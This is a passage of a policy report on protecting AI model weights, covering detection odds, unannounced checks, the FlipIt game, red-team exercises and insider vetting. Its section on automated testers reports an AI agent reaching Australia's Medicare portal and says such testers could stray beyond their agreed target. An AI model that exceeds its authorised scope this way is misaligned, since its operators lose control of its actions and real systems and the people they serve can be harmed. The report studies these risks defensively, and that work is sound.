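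In at least two cases the intruders also copied entire virtual servers that held passwords or controlled access. These servers probably had security software installed, but the intruders never switched the copies on, so the software never ran on them. In one logged example, they deleted a copy less than half an hour after creating it.

Suppose monitoring covers the places where half of all intruders are, and has a 10% chance of revealing each of them every day. The other half are in blind spots, where it has no chance of revealing them. The average daily chance is 5%, but the chance of discovering a randomly chosen intruder within 30 days is 48%, compared with 79% if every intruder faced a 5% daily chance. However long the monitoring continues, the chance can never exceed 50%, because it never reveals the intruders in the blind spots.

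Periodic assessments aren't independent either if every assessor starts from the same incomplete list of systems, so hiring a different assessor may not help.

A different kind of check can help more than repeating the same one. Mandiant knew of several customers who found the BRICKSTORM malware by scanning their backups. In other cases, the intruders had already removed it from the affected machines, and investigators found it only in backup images. The recommended searches begin with an inventory of devices that standard security tools don't cover. A search like this every few months could help more against a skilled state attacker than running existing scans twice as often.

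### Announced and unannounced checks

The discussion so far assumes that the intruder enters at a random time. An intruder who knows the schedule can enter just after one assessment and leave just before the next. With assessments every three years, the intruder could stay for almost three years without any risk of an assessor finding them on the premises or in the network. An assessor could detect the intrusion only from traces it left behind.

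State attackers can learn when an assessment is due, because a contractor that hires its own assessor has to agree a date, and the date will appear in emails and calendars. The intruders who used the BRICKSTORM backdoor were often interested in the email of particular people, including developers and system administrators. In one case, after the victim had begun investigating, they installed a new copy of the backdoor with a built-in timer that kept it silent until a date months in the future, presumably so that it would outlast the investigation.

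Unannounced checks make this kind of planning harder. Suppose perfect checks come at random, with the same chance every day and an average of one every T days. The chance that at least one falls within a stay of D days is 1 − e^(−D/T), where e is about 2.718. With an average of three years between checks, an intruder who stays for almost three years faces a 63% chance of discovery instead of zero.

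For a 30-day stay the chance is still only 2.7%, because making checks unannounced helps little when they are so rare. If unannounced checks came once a month on average, the chance for a 30-day stay would also be 63%.

Random checks take longer on average to reach an intruder who doesn't know the schedule. If the intruder arrives at a random time, regular checks every T days reach them after T/2 days on average. Fully random checks at the same average rate take T days, because they sometimes leave long gaps. Random checks are therefore better only against an intruder who can predict regular ones, and it seems safer to assume that state attackers can.

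A regulator could announce that it will inspect each AI developer four times a year on average and keep only the dates secret. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) describes similar security games, in which the attacker knows the defender's randomised policy but not which action the random draw has selected. The regulator would need to keep some chance of a second visit soon after each inspection. If it promised exactly one visit per quarter, an intruder who saw the assessors arrive in January would be safe from inspection until April.

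Unannounced checks also prevent the organisation from preparing for them. This matters for controls that staff perform only when they expect an audit, such as reviewing access logs. But surprise visits are disruptive, and the people who understand a system may be away. Automated checks are much easier to randomise. A FedRAMP provider that has to validate its machines every three days could run the check at unpredictable times within that limit with almost no extra effort.

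### The FlipIt game

The best-known mathematical treatment of this problem is FlipIt, a game that models stealthy attacks (van Dijk, Juels, Oprea and Rivest, 2013).

A defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a server or a password. Either can take control at any time by making a "move", which always succeeds but has a cost. The defender's move might be reinstalling the server's software, and the attacker's might be breaking in. Neither player sees the other's moves, and a player learns who had control only by moving. Each player's score, or benefit, is

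γ − kα,

where γ is the fraction of time the player has control, α is the number of moves the player makes per day, and k is the cost of one move, measured in days of control.

If both players move at regular intervals from random starting points, and neither learns anything about the other during the game, each player's share of control depends on how often they both move. Suppose the defender reinstalls the server every 30 days and the attacker breaks in every 90. The attacker then breaks in during one of every three 30-day intervals and keeps control for half of that interval on average, which is a sixth of the time overall. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that, against an opponent who learns nothing, moving at regular intervals is better than moving at random intervals with the same average, because regular moves avoid long gaps, much as regular checks do.

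The result changes if the attacker can adapt, learning with each move when the defender last moved. If the defender reinstalls the server every 30 days, such an attacker soon knows when every future reinstallation will happen, breaks in immediately after each one and controls the server almost all the time.

The defender can respond by making the intervals between reinstallations random. In the version that van Dijk and colleagues analyse most fully, the chance of a reinstallation is the same every day. The attacker still learns when the last one happened, but this no longer helps to predict the next. The attacker's best response is to break in at regular intervals, or not to attack at all if the defender reinstalls often enough.

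Suppose each break-in uses resources that the attacker values as much as 10 days of control. If the defender reinstalls at random, once every 30 days on average, the paper's formulas imply that the attacker should break in about every 36 days. The defender then controls the server about 41% of the time, compared with almost never under the regular schedule with the same number of reinstallations.

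Frequent reinstalls can deter an attacker even when their timing is predictable. If the defender reinstalls more often than every 10 days in this example, each break-in takes more resources than the resulting control is worth, so a rational attacker gives up. This is practical only if reinstalling takes far fewer resources than breaking in. Virtual machines help because staff can restore them from a clean copy within minutes.

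In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues, the defender did better by waiting a fixed time plus a random time after each move than by moving at completely random intervals. The defender's benefit rose from 0.13 to 0.16 when both players' moves cost the same, and from 0.75 to 0.86 when the attacker's moves cost four times as much. The best schedule against an adaptive attacker remained an open problem. *QFlip* (2019) explored a strategy that learns as it plays.

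Based on these results, *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, recommends randomising the intervals between password resets instead of following the common rule of resetting them every 90 days. It also advises defenders to monitor their systems for information about the attacker's moves and to hide when they make their own moves.

FlipIt assumes that a defender's move always restores control, which is more optimistic than reality. According to Kutscher, BRICKSTORM routinely survived restarts and standard clean-up. Its operators typically kept two or more compromised appliances as backups, so cleaning one machine would not have removed them. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest a variant in which a move works only with some probability, which would be closer to the chance p in the detection model.

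### Regaining control doesn't recover a copy

FlipIt suits a password or a server because the defender can regain control of it, but reinstalling a server doesn't retrieve weights a thief has already copied.

FlipIt's scoring is therefore a poor fit for model theft. A defender who controlled a server 95% of the time would score very well, but the attacker would still control it for 18 days a year, and copying a model can take only a few hours. Van Dijk and colleagues limit their application of the game to attackers who want persistent control, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission".

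The result about forcing the attacker to give up doesn't apply to weight theft either, because it depends on the attacker earning a little more for each day of control. Suppose a state values a set of weights as highly as 1,000 days of control, and an attempt costs the equivalent of 10 days. Even a 5% chance of success is then worth 50 days, so the attempt is worthwhile. Frequent reinstallation can still help if an intruder needs several weeks to reach the weights and has to start again after each one, but it has to happen before the copy is complete.

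Later versions of the game address some of these limits. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for the Virtual Machines Migration Timing Problem* (2018) studies when to move virtual machines to limit data leakage, and mentions FlipIt variants that include leakage or insiders who help outside attackers. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) also adds insiders, but its basic game still assumes that players gain by controlling a single, indivisible resource.

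FlipIt remains useful for the things that protect the weights, such as administrators' passwords, encryption keys and the servers that grant access. Regaining control of these can protect the developer's next model, even if the current one has already been stolen.

To protect the current model, monitoring must detect the intruder before the copy is complete. If an intruder needs five days to find and copy the weights, monitoring with a 5% chance of detection each day catches them in time in 23% of cases. If other defences stretch this to 60 days, the figure rises to 95%. For the skilled intruder, with a daily detection chance of 0.1%, the same delay raises it from 0.5% to only 6%.

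## Testing defences with simulated attacks

The previous section assumed the chances of detection. An organisation can partly measure these chances by hiring a "red team" to play the attacker. The team tries to reach the asset by any route the agreed rules allow, and the organisers record how far it gets and when the defenders notice.

A simulated attack shows whether the safeguards together stop someone, including someone who uses a route that isn't on any checklist, while checking controls shows whether each safeguard is in place. In the earlier example, a red team might well have found the forgotten second cluster because the team wouldn't have started from the developer's own list of systems.

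The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains that ordinary penetration tests look for technical flaws, often in a single system, and don't show how the whole organisation would cope with a targeted attack. The US nuclear regulator and the European Union both run programmes of simulated attacks that try to show this.

### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has staged mock assaults on nuclear power plants since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it began holding these "force-on-force" inspections every three years instead of every eight. Federal law now requires them at least that often.

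Each exercise uses a defined adversary. The NRC's "design basis threat" describes the characteristics, equipment and tactics of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. Power plants must prevent sabotage that could release radiation. Two fuel facilities that handle highly enriched uranium must also prevent theft, which makes them a closer parallel to an AI developer protecting model weights.

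NRC staff described the inspection in a background paper in early 2026:

1. **Planning week.** Inspectors tour the site, study its plan of defence and rehearse attacks on a tabletop. They write scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, and the mock attackers turn these into detailed missions.
2. **Two weeks of preparation.** The mock attackers rehearse. The plant prepares the simulations and can object to anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the defined threat. From 2027 this stage lasts three weeks.
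3. **Exercise week.** The mock attackers try to reach a chosen set of safety equipment and simulate destroying it, while the plant's guards try to stop them. Both sides use laser equipment in place of live weapons. A separate shift of guards continues to protect the plant.

The industry manages the teams of mock attackers, including one under the Nuclear Energy Institute, its lobbying group. NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise the teams to limit the conflict of interest. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* adds that active-duty special operations forces help write the scenarios and independently evaluate how well the mock attackers perform.

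The table combines the 2024 results from the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* with the results in the following year's edition, *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*.

| Result | Meaning | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the chosen equipment | 34 | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers "destroyed" some of it, but not all | 0 | 1 |
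| Ineffective | The attackers "destroyed" all of it | 0 | 2 |
| Indeterminate | A problem with the exercise prevented a verdict | 4 | 0 |

The formal consequences of failure are mild. The NRC gave all eight ineffective exercises between 2018 and 2025 its lowest rating, "very low" security significance. The plant must correct the weakness, after which the NRC takes no further action. More serious findings can lead to extra inspections or an order to shut down. Leniency may be sensible if it makes plants more willing to accept difficult scenarios, but it also means the exercise is mainly a way to find faults.

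Simulated attacks do seem to find weaknesses. Lyman (2026) writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the NRC had tested 57 plants by 1998 and that 27 failed to stop the mock attackers, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. He estimates that about 5–10% of plants have failed each year since the programme's redesign. The NRC's own count suggests a figure near the bottom of that range, if the NRC carried out about 18 inspections a year throughout and no plant failed twice in one inspection.

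We can't credit the tests with all of this improvement, because the NRC also tightened its security requirements after 2001. But the NRC background paper says the exercises still reveal weaknesses that aren't readily visible in security plans and other documents. This is good evidence that simulated attacks add something to control checks, especially since the plants had already been through many inspections.

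### The NRC steps back

The NRC is nevertheless giving up some control of the exercises. In January 2026 it went from running two exercises per inspection to running one and more closely observing another run by the plant. NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposes returning to two, because a single exercise may end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack.

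The commissioners refused on 2 April. Their decision, in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), keeps one exercise and gives plants a larger part in writing the scenarios. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the plant will conduct the exercise and the NRC will only observe.

The decision also changes how the NRC describes results, to emphasise learning and correcting weaknesses. NRC staff had proposed dropping labels such as "effective" and "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that this would help both sides focus on what they could learn. He also argued that involving plant operators would make scenarios more realistic because they know their own buildings best, and said that the NRC would still choose the target.

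Lyman, of the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, calls the move to plant-run exercises legally dubious. He points out that the NRC's staff had not offered the commissioners this option. The law requires the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence an exercise. Gardner reported in *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants* that the NRC replied that such concerns are "significantly reduced" as the programme moves from pass-or-fail tests to training.

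That reply is reasonable if the exercise is only training, but it wouldn't work for a certificate, because customers and governments would rely on the result. The staff paper also acknowledges that the annual report to Congress would no longer contain formal outcomes, so outsiders could not compile the table above for future years.

Force-on-force exercises test guards, barriers and alarms. The NRC relies on inspections to check computer networks. These inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. The NRC is reducing their frequency from every two years to every three, which its staff concede could delay the discovery of weaknesses that plants don't find themselves.

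### Secret tests of European banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies a similar idea to computer networks. Authorities select financial firms that must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the criteria for selecting firms and the rules for each phase of a test. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) is the responsible authority for significant banks.

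Authorities can use the TIBER-EU framework as a detailed manual for these tests. The ECB announced in ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) that the framework now matched the DORA rules. A test has four stages:

1. **Preparation.** The bank appoints a small control team and settles which critical functions the test will cover.
2. **Threat intelligence.** A specialist provider studies who is likely to attack this particular bank and how, and the test's scenarios draw on its findings.
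3. **The attack.** Red-team testers carry out the scenarios on the bank's live systems. The bank's security staff don't know about the test.
4. **Closure.** The testers and defenders report on what happened, and the bank learns where its defences were weak.

An unofficial guide, DORA TLPT's *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, gives a minimum of 12 weeks for the attack and four more for the testers' report. The defenders then write their own report and review the attack with the testers, within a ten-week window.

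Secrecy is the biggest difference from the nuclear exercises. A plant's guards know an exercise is coming, so it measures how well they fight when ready. A bank's security staff aren't told about the test, so it also measures whether they notice the intrusion. Because the organisers know exactly when the testers got in, they can calculate the dwell time, which nobody can do reliably for a real intruder who has erased the logs. The control team does know about the test, though, and could quietly tighten security beforehand, which is one reason for the authority to follow the test closely.

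The ECB says that a TIBER-EU test does not end in a pass or a fail. This encourages a bank to let testers attack its weakest points, but it gives outsiders little evidence of how secure the bank is. A regime for AI developers could keep the details confidential and still require the overseer to record whether the testers reached the target, whether the defenders noticed in time and whether a repeat test confirmed the repairs.

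Both programmes are still point-in-time assessments. Even a 12-week attack covers only about 8% of a three-year cycle. The ECB cites the cost and resources required as the reason for not expecting more frequent tests.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a red team makes ten independent attempts to reach a set of model weights, and all ten fail. If each attempt has a chance q of succeeding, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − q)^10. This equals 5% when

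q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

A developer whose defences fail against 26% of attempts would still have a one in 20 chance of stopping all ten simulated attacks. This makes 26% the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but ten attempts are too few to show that. If it were 26%, an attacker who made ten more attempts of the same quality would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

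| Independent attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 34 | 8% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single test in which the red team fails proves very little. The team would have to fail about 300 times in a row to show that attempts succeed no more than 1% of the time.

The row for 34 attempts matches the NRC's results for 2024, when all 34 exercises with a clear outcome were effective. That record was consistent with a failure rate of up to 8%. The following year, two of 33 exercises (6%) were ineffective. If the true failure rate had been 6% in both years, the chance of no failures in 2024 would have been 12%, so the two failures don't show that security had worsened.

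As with repeated monitoring, the attempts may not be independent. Ten attempts by the same red team in the same month may provide little more evidence than one. Using several teams with different backgrounds and starting points would be more informative, and one team might begin with an ordinary employee's access. The developer must also avoid combining results from before and after a major change, such as rebuilding the network, because the earlier attempts tested a different system.

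A successful attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one, because it proves that at least one route to the weights existed and usually shows the developer what to fix.

### Why weeks of testing can't represent a state

A red team of six people working for 12 weeks puts about 1.4 person-years into an attack. RAND's upper figure for a standard operation by a leading state is 100 people working for a year, roughly 70 times as much effort, and such a state's top-priority operations are far larger.

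More time alone makes an attacker much more likely to succeed. If a red team has a 10% chance of reaching the weights in 12 weeks, an attacker of the same size and skill who could keep trying for three years would have the equivalent of 13 such tests, and a 75% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^13). This assumes that the attacker learns nothing along the way. A real attacker would learn a good deal, although the defenders might also notice the earlier attempts and respond.

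Commercial testers also rarely have the zero-days (unknown software flaws) that a state is likely to hold, and would be reluctant to use them in a test. The organisers can partly make up for this by giving testers the access that such a flaw would provide and seeing whether the remaining defences stop them. The test no longer shows how likely an attacker is to get in, but it uses the limited time to examine what would happen afterwards. For weights, that may be more useful to know, since it seems safest to assume that a determined state will get into some part of the network.

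The simulated adversary can also be too weak. The NRC's staff plan to cap how many of the defined threat's attributes a single scenario can include, using a scoring system that the industry is developing. According to the staff paper, this would keep scenarios challenging but "reasonable for a private security force to defend against". The staff also plan to stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly.

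This has a practical justification, since guards would learn little from an exercise they could not win. But AI developers would have the same reason to ask for a manageable adversary. If a regime based its scenarios on attacks a company could afford to stop, a clean result would be little evidence that the company could stop a state with more to spend.

### What government testers could add

Government testers could narrow the gap. They may know which methods foreign services are using now, including some that no private company has seen, and may have access to flaws that aren't publicly known. The special operations forces in the nuclear exercises are a precedent for lending this kind of expertise to a civilian regulator. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) includes independent government penetration testing in one of its proposed regimes.

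Government testing has limits too. An intelligence agency might refuse to use its best tools on a company's network, because the company's logs could reveal them. If the findings were classified, a foreign government would have to take a clean result on trust. The testers would also learn how to steal the developer's model weights, so the developer would need to trust the agency's security. Attackers might have years to work, whereas even a well-equipped government team would have at most months to complete its test.

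### What AI models change

Much of the cost of a red-team test is the time of scarce specialists. AI models that can do part of this work make it affordable to repeat tests every week or after every important change to the network. Weekly tests over three years would give 156 attempts. If the attempts were independent and all failed, the upper limit on the success rate would be 1.9%.

Repeated automated tests would be far from independent, because a model is likely to try similar things each time and miss the same weaknesses. A long clean record would mainly show that this particular model, with these instructions and tools, couldn't reach the weights. That would still be useful to know, particularly if less skilled attackers are using similar models. Automated tests would also be good at catching a safeguard that had stopped working since the previous week. They seem less likely to replace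 a patient human team that studies the organisation and its staff.

Attackers benefit from the same progress. Lyman lists AI-boosted cyberattacks among the technologies increasing the danger to nuclear plants. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to Australia's Medicare portal, which shows that human hackers are no longer the only ones who can get into real systems.

This makes a three-year cycle harder to justify. A clean result can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers improve when more capable models come out. A regime could require a new test whenever a substantially more capable model becomes available, as well as at fixed intervals. Frontier developers have an advantage here because they can test their own defences with their newest models before releasing them.

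### Continuous testing on live systems

Automated tools could make testing continuous in the same sense as monitoring. A developer might run automated tests at unpredictable times every week and bring in a human red team once a year. The overseer would need to see all the results, because otherwise the developer could run hundreds of tests and report only the ones it passed.

The ECB warns that tests on live systems can crash them, interrupt services, and cause data to be lost, altered or disclosed. At an AI developer, a careless test might interrupt an expensive training run or open a real path to the weights. Testers could instead target a dummy file of the same size as the weights and under the same protections, so that a successful test wouldn't put the model at risk.

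Frequent tests could also make the defenders less alert. If most alarms are tests, staff may start to assume that every alarm is one, which could help a real intruder. Staff should therefore investigate each alarm as if it were real until the control team, which knows the schedule, tells them otherwise. The control team would have to confirm that the activity came from the testers before calling off the response. The nuclear exercises deal with a similar problem by keeping a second shift of guards on duty, and a developer could likewise keep some security staff out of the test.

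Automated testers bring a further risk because they need access to the network and tools for attacking it, and an intruder who took control of one would gain both. A tester could also stray beyond its agreed target, and the developer might not notice quickly, as in the Medicare case. The developer would need to limit what the tester could reach, record its actions on a system it couldn't alter, and have a person ready to stop it.

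Running most automated tests on a copy of the network would avoid many of these dangers. But the copy would contain only the systems the developer remembered to include, so it would leave out a system like the forgotten second cluster. Some tests still have to take place on the live network, with close supervision and testers who are free to look for systems that aren't on the list.

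## Checking insiders periodically and continuously

Red teams mostly simulate outside attackers. An insider already has an account, a badge and the trust of colleagues, and may do nothing that looks like an attack until the theft. Organisations that hold valuable secrets therefore check their people as well as their networks.

The closest comparison for an AI developer is the US system of security clearances, which permit people to see classified information. For decades, the government reinvestigated each clearance holder every five to ten years. It now searches records about them continuously, which is much the same change that FedRAMP is making for cloud services.

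### From reinvestigation to continuous vetting

The reform, called Trusted Workforce 2.0, began in 2018, when the government had a backlog of about 725,000 cases, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025). For people who already have a clearance, the main change is "continuous vetting", which consists largely of automated record checks.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most federal background investigations. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* lists the records it checks, which cover crime, terrorism, finances, credit and foreign travel, as well as public records. DCSA (2022) divides the process into four steps:

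1. **Alert.** A database produces new information about a clearance holder, such as an arrest.
2. **Assessment.** DCSA decides whether the alert is valid and worth investigating.
3. **Investigation.** Investigators and adjudicators (the officials who rule on clearances) gather the facts.
4. **Determination.** Adjudicators suspend, revoke or uphold the clearance.

The first step can be very fast. Stars and Stripes (2021) quoted William Lietzau, then DCSA's director, as saying that a drunk-driving charge would "come in the next day". The later steps depend on people, and DCSA may try to help someone resolve a problem before it considers taking away their clearance.

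DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of the reform. DCSA (2026) still requires cleared contractors to submit an updated questionnaire every five years.

### How much earlier problems surface

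According to a DCSA (2021) briefing to industry, detection came seven years and one month before the next reinvestigation would have begun for people with Secret clearances, and two years and seven months before it for those with Top Secret clearances. In one case, DCSA learned of an arrest warrant for attempted murder five and a half years before the person's next reinvestigation (Federal Times, 2021).

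These figures overstate the benefit, because the government could also learn of problems without a reinvestigation. Of the 44,000 valid alerts in the briefing, 19,000 (43%) concerned something nobody had reported. The employee or somebody else had already reported the rest.

Most alerts involved crime or money. Debts may make someone easier to bribe, but few people in debt become spies, and a careful spy may have no debts or arrests. DCSA's briefing did not include the number of spies caught. In 2017, GAO recommended that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence develop ways to measure how well an earlier form of the programme worked. MeriTalk later reported that GAO had found the office still had not assessed the programme's performance.

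### What GAO criticises

GAO reported that more than 53,700 staff in non-sensitive "public trust" positions were enrolled in continuous vetting by March 2025. Misconduct in these positions could damage the public's trust in government but wouldn't affect national security. DCSA's director confirmed that the agency was not vetting everyone enrolled. This is GAO's most troubling finding for anyone designing a certification regime, because an assessor who counted enrolments would have reported a control that did not exist for some of the staff.

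GAO also blames delays on the programme's computer system, which the Pentagon has been developing since 2016. In February 2026 GAO found that the system still had no reliable schedule, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Warns of Ongoing Schedule Gaps in NBIS Personnel Vetting Program*. About half of the 45 agencies GAO surveyed said the reform had improved their ability to manage risk when bringing in new staff, but only an estimated 22% of contractors agreed. The council rated progress on risk management "Poor" in mid-2026, citing delays in improving continuous vetting.

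Faster alerts have also moved the backlog to a later stage. DCSA investigations needed to resolve alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). In September, contractors complained that unresolved alerts were stopping employees from moving to new programmes, and ClearanceJobs reported that industry had no reliable timeline for resolving them.

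### Watching what people do

Continuous vetting covers a person's life outside work, so it would show that an engineer has been arrested but not that the engineer has copied a model. Activity monitoring covers what people do on the organisation's systems, including the files they open, the commands they run and the data they send out.

AI developers may need to monitor more than file access. An article in Just Security argues that they should log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses, because a powerful model can produce sensitive technical information that was never in any stored file.

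Other safeguards limit what one person can do. Compartmented access restricts each person to the information their job requires. Dual authorisation blocks a sensitive action, such as exporting weights, until two authorised people approve it. A related rule, two-person integrity, prohibits anyone from being alone in a sensitive area.

Two-person rules fail if both people are working for the attacker. Suppose a developer has 40 people who can approve exports, and a foreign state has recruited two of them. If a recruit can choose the second approver, the state can export the weights whenever it likes. If the system picks the second approver at random, it has a one in 39 chance of picking the other recruit, and each failed attempt risks exposing the first. NIST similarly advises organisations to consider rotating approval duties.

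| Safeguard | What an assessor can confirm in one visit | What the assessor needs records over time to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Staff files contain completed checks | The organisation repeats checks on time and acts on alerts |
| Activity monitoring | A test download sets off an alert | Security staff investigate real alerts promptly |
| Dual authorisation | The system refuses a test export with one approval | Staff rarely use emergency overrides, and approvers read the requests |
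| Two-person integrity | The door won't admit one person alone | Nobody was alone inside during a night shift |
| Compartmented access | Today's access list matches people's jobs | Managers remove access when people change jobs |

A visit gives the most assurance about dual authorisation and compartments, because software can enforce them the same way every day. Vetting and activity monitoring depend on people following up, so an assessor who sees only the forms and the software learns fairly little.

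### Twenty false alarms for one thief

Suppose an AI developer has 2,000 staff, one of whom is a thief. It uses a method that catches 95% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. The method will probably flag the thief, but it will also flag about 20 of the 1,999 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is the thief is therefore

0.95 / (0.95 + 19.99) ≈ 4.5%.

About 19 out of 20 people the method flags have done nothing wrong, even though it sounds accurate. Real methods are probably worse. Known thieves are so rare that it is hard to measure what share of them a method would catch.

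| Change to the example | Expected false alarms | Chance that a flagged person is the thief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5% |
| The method catches 99% of thieves | 20 | 5% |
| The method wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent people | 2 | 32% |
| The developer checks only the 50 people who can reach the weights, including the thief | 0.5 | 66% |
| The developer acts only if a second, independent method of the same quality also flags the person | 0.2 | 82% |

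Giving fewer people access to the weights helps a great deal, while catching a larger share of thieves barely helps, which is a reason to set up compartments before buying better monitoring software. The result in the last row assumes that the two methods make different mistakes. If both wrongly flag people who work at night, for example, the second method adds little.

The example also assumes there is a thief. If the chance of that is one in ten, a flagged person is the thief less than 0.5% of the time. Repeating the check adds false alarms. If the developer ran it every month and the errors were independent, about 11% of innocent staff would be flagged at least once over a year.

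A flag is therefore a reason to look further, but is much too weak to justify an accusation or dismissal. An investigator could first check whether the person's project explains the activity, and interview the person only if it doesn't. The developer should keep the flag confidential and delete it from the person's record once the activity is explained. Otherwise, staff who work unusual hours or often change projects would accumulate flags that make them look suspicious.

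Careful investigation takes time, though. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 vetting alerts in one quarter and took 13 days on average to review them. It classed 92% as low-risk and 2% as high-risk. A thief could copy a model in a few hours, so a developer can't wait 13 days. It could instead pause suspicious transfers automatically until somebody reviews them. A pause would delay an innocent researcher by an afternoon, whereas a suspension could damage the person's career.

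### Linwei Ding and an alert explained away

Linwei Ding, the engineer in the Google theft mentioned earlier, began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022, according to US prosecutors. Over the next year he took more than 500 files about Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of those chips into a supercomputer for training models. He pasted the information into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

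Meanwhile, Ding had taken a senior role at one Chinese technology company and founded another, without telling Google. He also spent several months in China.

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of the work he had done, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company. Google then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, more than 19 months after they began.

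The FBI searched his home in January 2024 and arrested him in March. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

Google's monitoring eventually produced a valid alert, but Ding's explanation was plausible, and most such explanations are presumably true. Searching his older logs at that point would have been an easy way to test his explanation. Google still had those logs, which made it possible to reconstruct the theft but had not triggered an alert while it was happening.

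Google also found security footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days in December when Ding was in China. An assessor who read only the door records would have concluded that he was at work.

### Jack Teixeira and the colleagues who noticed

Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer networks at an intelligence unit and had a Top Secret clearance. From 2022 until his arrest on 13 April 2023, he shared classified information, including some about the war in Ukraine, with people he knew on the chat service Discord.

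His colleagues saw several warning signs, but he kept his access throughout. In September 2022 a supervisor learned that he had been taking notes on classified intelligence and told him to stop. In October, after he asked unusually specific questions at a briefing, his superiors told him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence. In January 2023 somebody saw him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job.

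The Air Force's Inspector General later found that a few members of the unit knew much of this and deliberately withheld some of it from security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction. If any of them had reported everything they knew, the leaks would probably have ended months earlier. The Inspector General also found that night-shift staff could be alone for hours and that the unit did not monitor what people printed. Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November.

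Federal Times reported in October 2021 that continuous vetting covered all Defense Department clearance holders, so it presumably covered Teixeira. But posting secrets in a private chat doesn't create a criminal or financial record until somebody finds out. Activity monitoring and a two-person rule would have had a better chance of stopping him.

His colleagues' fear of an overreaction is also a practical reason to handle false alarms gently. People are more likely to report a worry about a colleague if they expect a fair and quiet inquiry. A developer that suspends everyone its software flags may discourage its staff from reporting, and colleagues were the best source of warning in this case.

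### The personnel tiers of the SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public proposal for AI developers. It is a preliminary draft for protection at RAND's highest security level, and also covers networks and hardware. The draft sorts every position into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by how much access the position gives to the most important models and the systems that protect them.

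| Tier | Main requirements at this tier |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Baseline checks, a confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts and restrictions on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and referees, notice of travel, and acknowledgement of dual-authorisation duties |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians of the weights, intensive monitoring of their work on restricted systems, and restrictions after they leave |

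Under the draft, everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's questionnaire for clearance holders. The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1, and the interval shortens at higher tiers, to 13 months at SenL-5. It also screens people again when continuous monitoring raises a concern or they move to a more sensitive job.

Only people at SenL-5 can enter the areas that house the protected network without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people must authorise any operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. Thiergart and colleagues consider this especially important because of the limits of private vetting.

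Those limits raise one of the draft's main open questions, whether a company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Thiergart and colleagues call the tiers the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances. But a company can't normally search terrorism databases or ask an intelligence agency whether an applicant has met a foreign spy. Someone who lied on a company's form would also usually just lose the job, whereas lying on the government's form is a crime.

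The draft suggests that companies could get government help through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also includes personnel security in a proposed national programme to protect AI systems.

Private vetting alone seems unlikely to be enough against a state that can recruit or plant an employee with a clean record. Government vetting would help, but Teixeira passed it, so it can't replace limits on what each person can do. It would add little work for the government. If five developers each had 50 custodians, there would be 250 more people to vet. According to Jamison, about 948,000 contractor employees are already in continuous vetting, and they are only a quarter of the people enrolled.

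### Objections from privacy, employment law and discrimination

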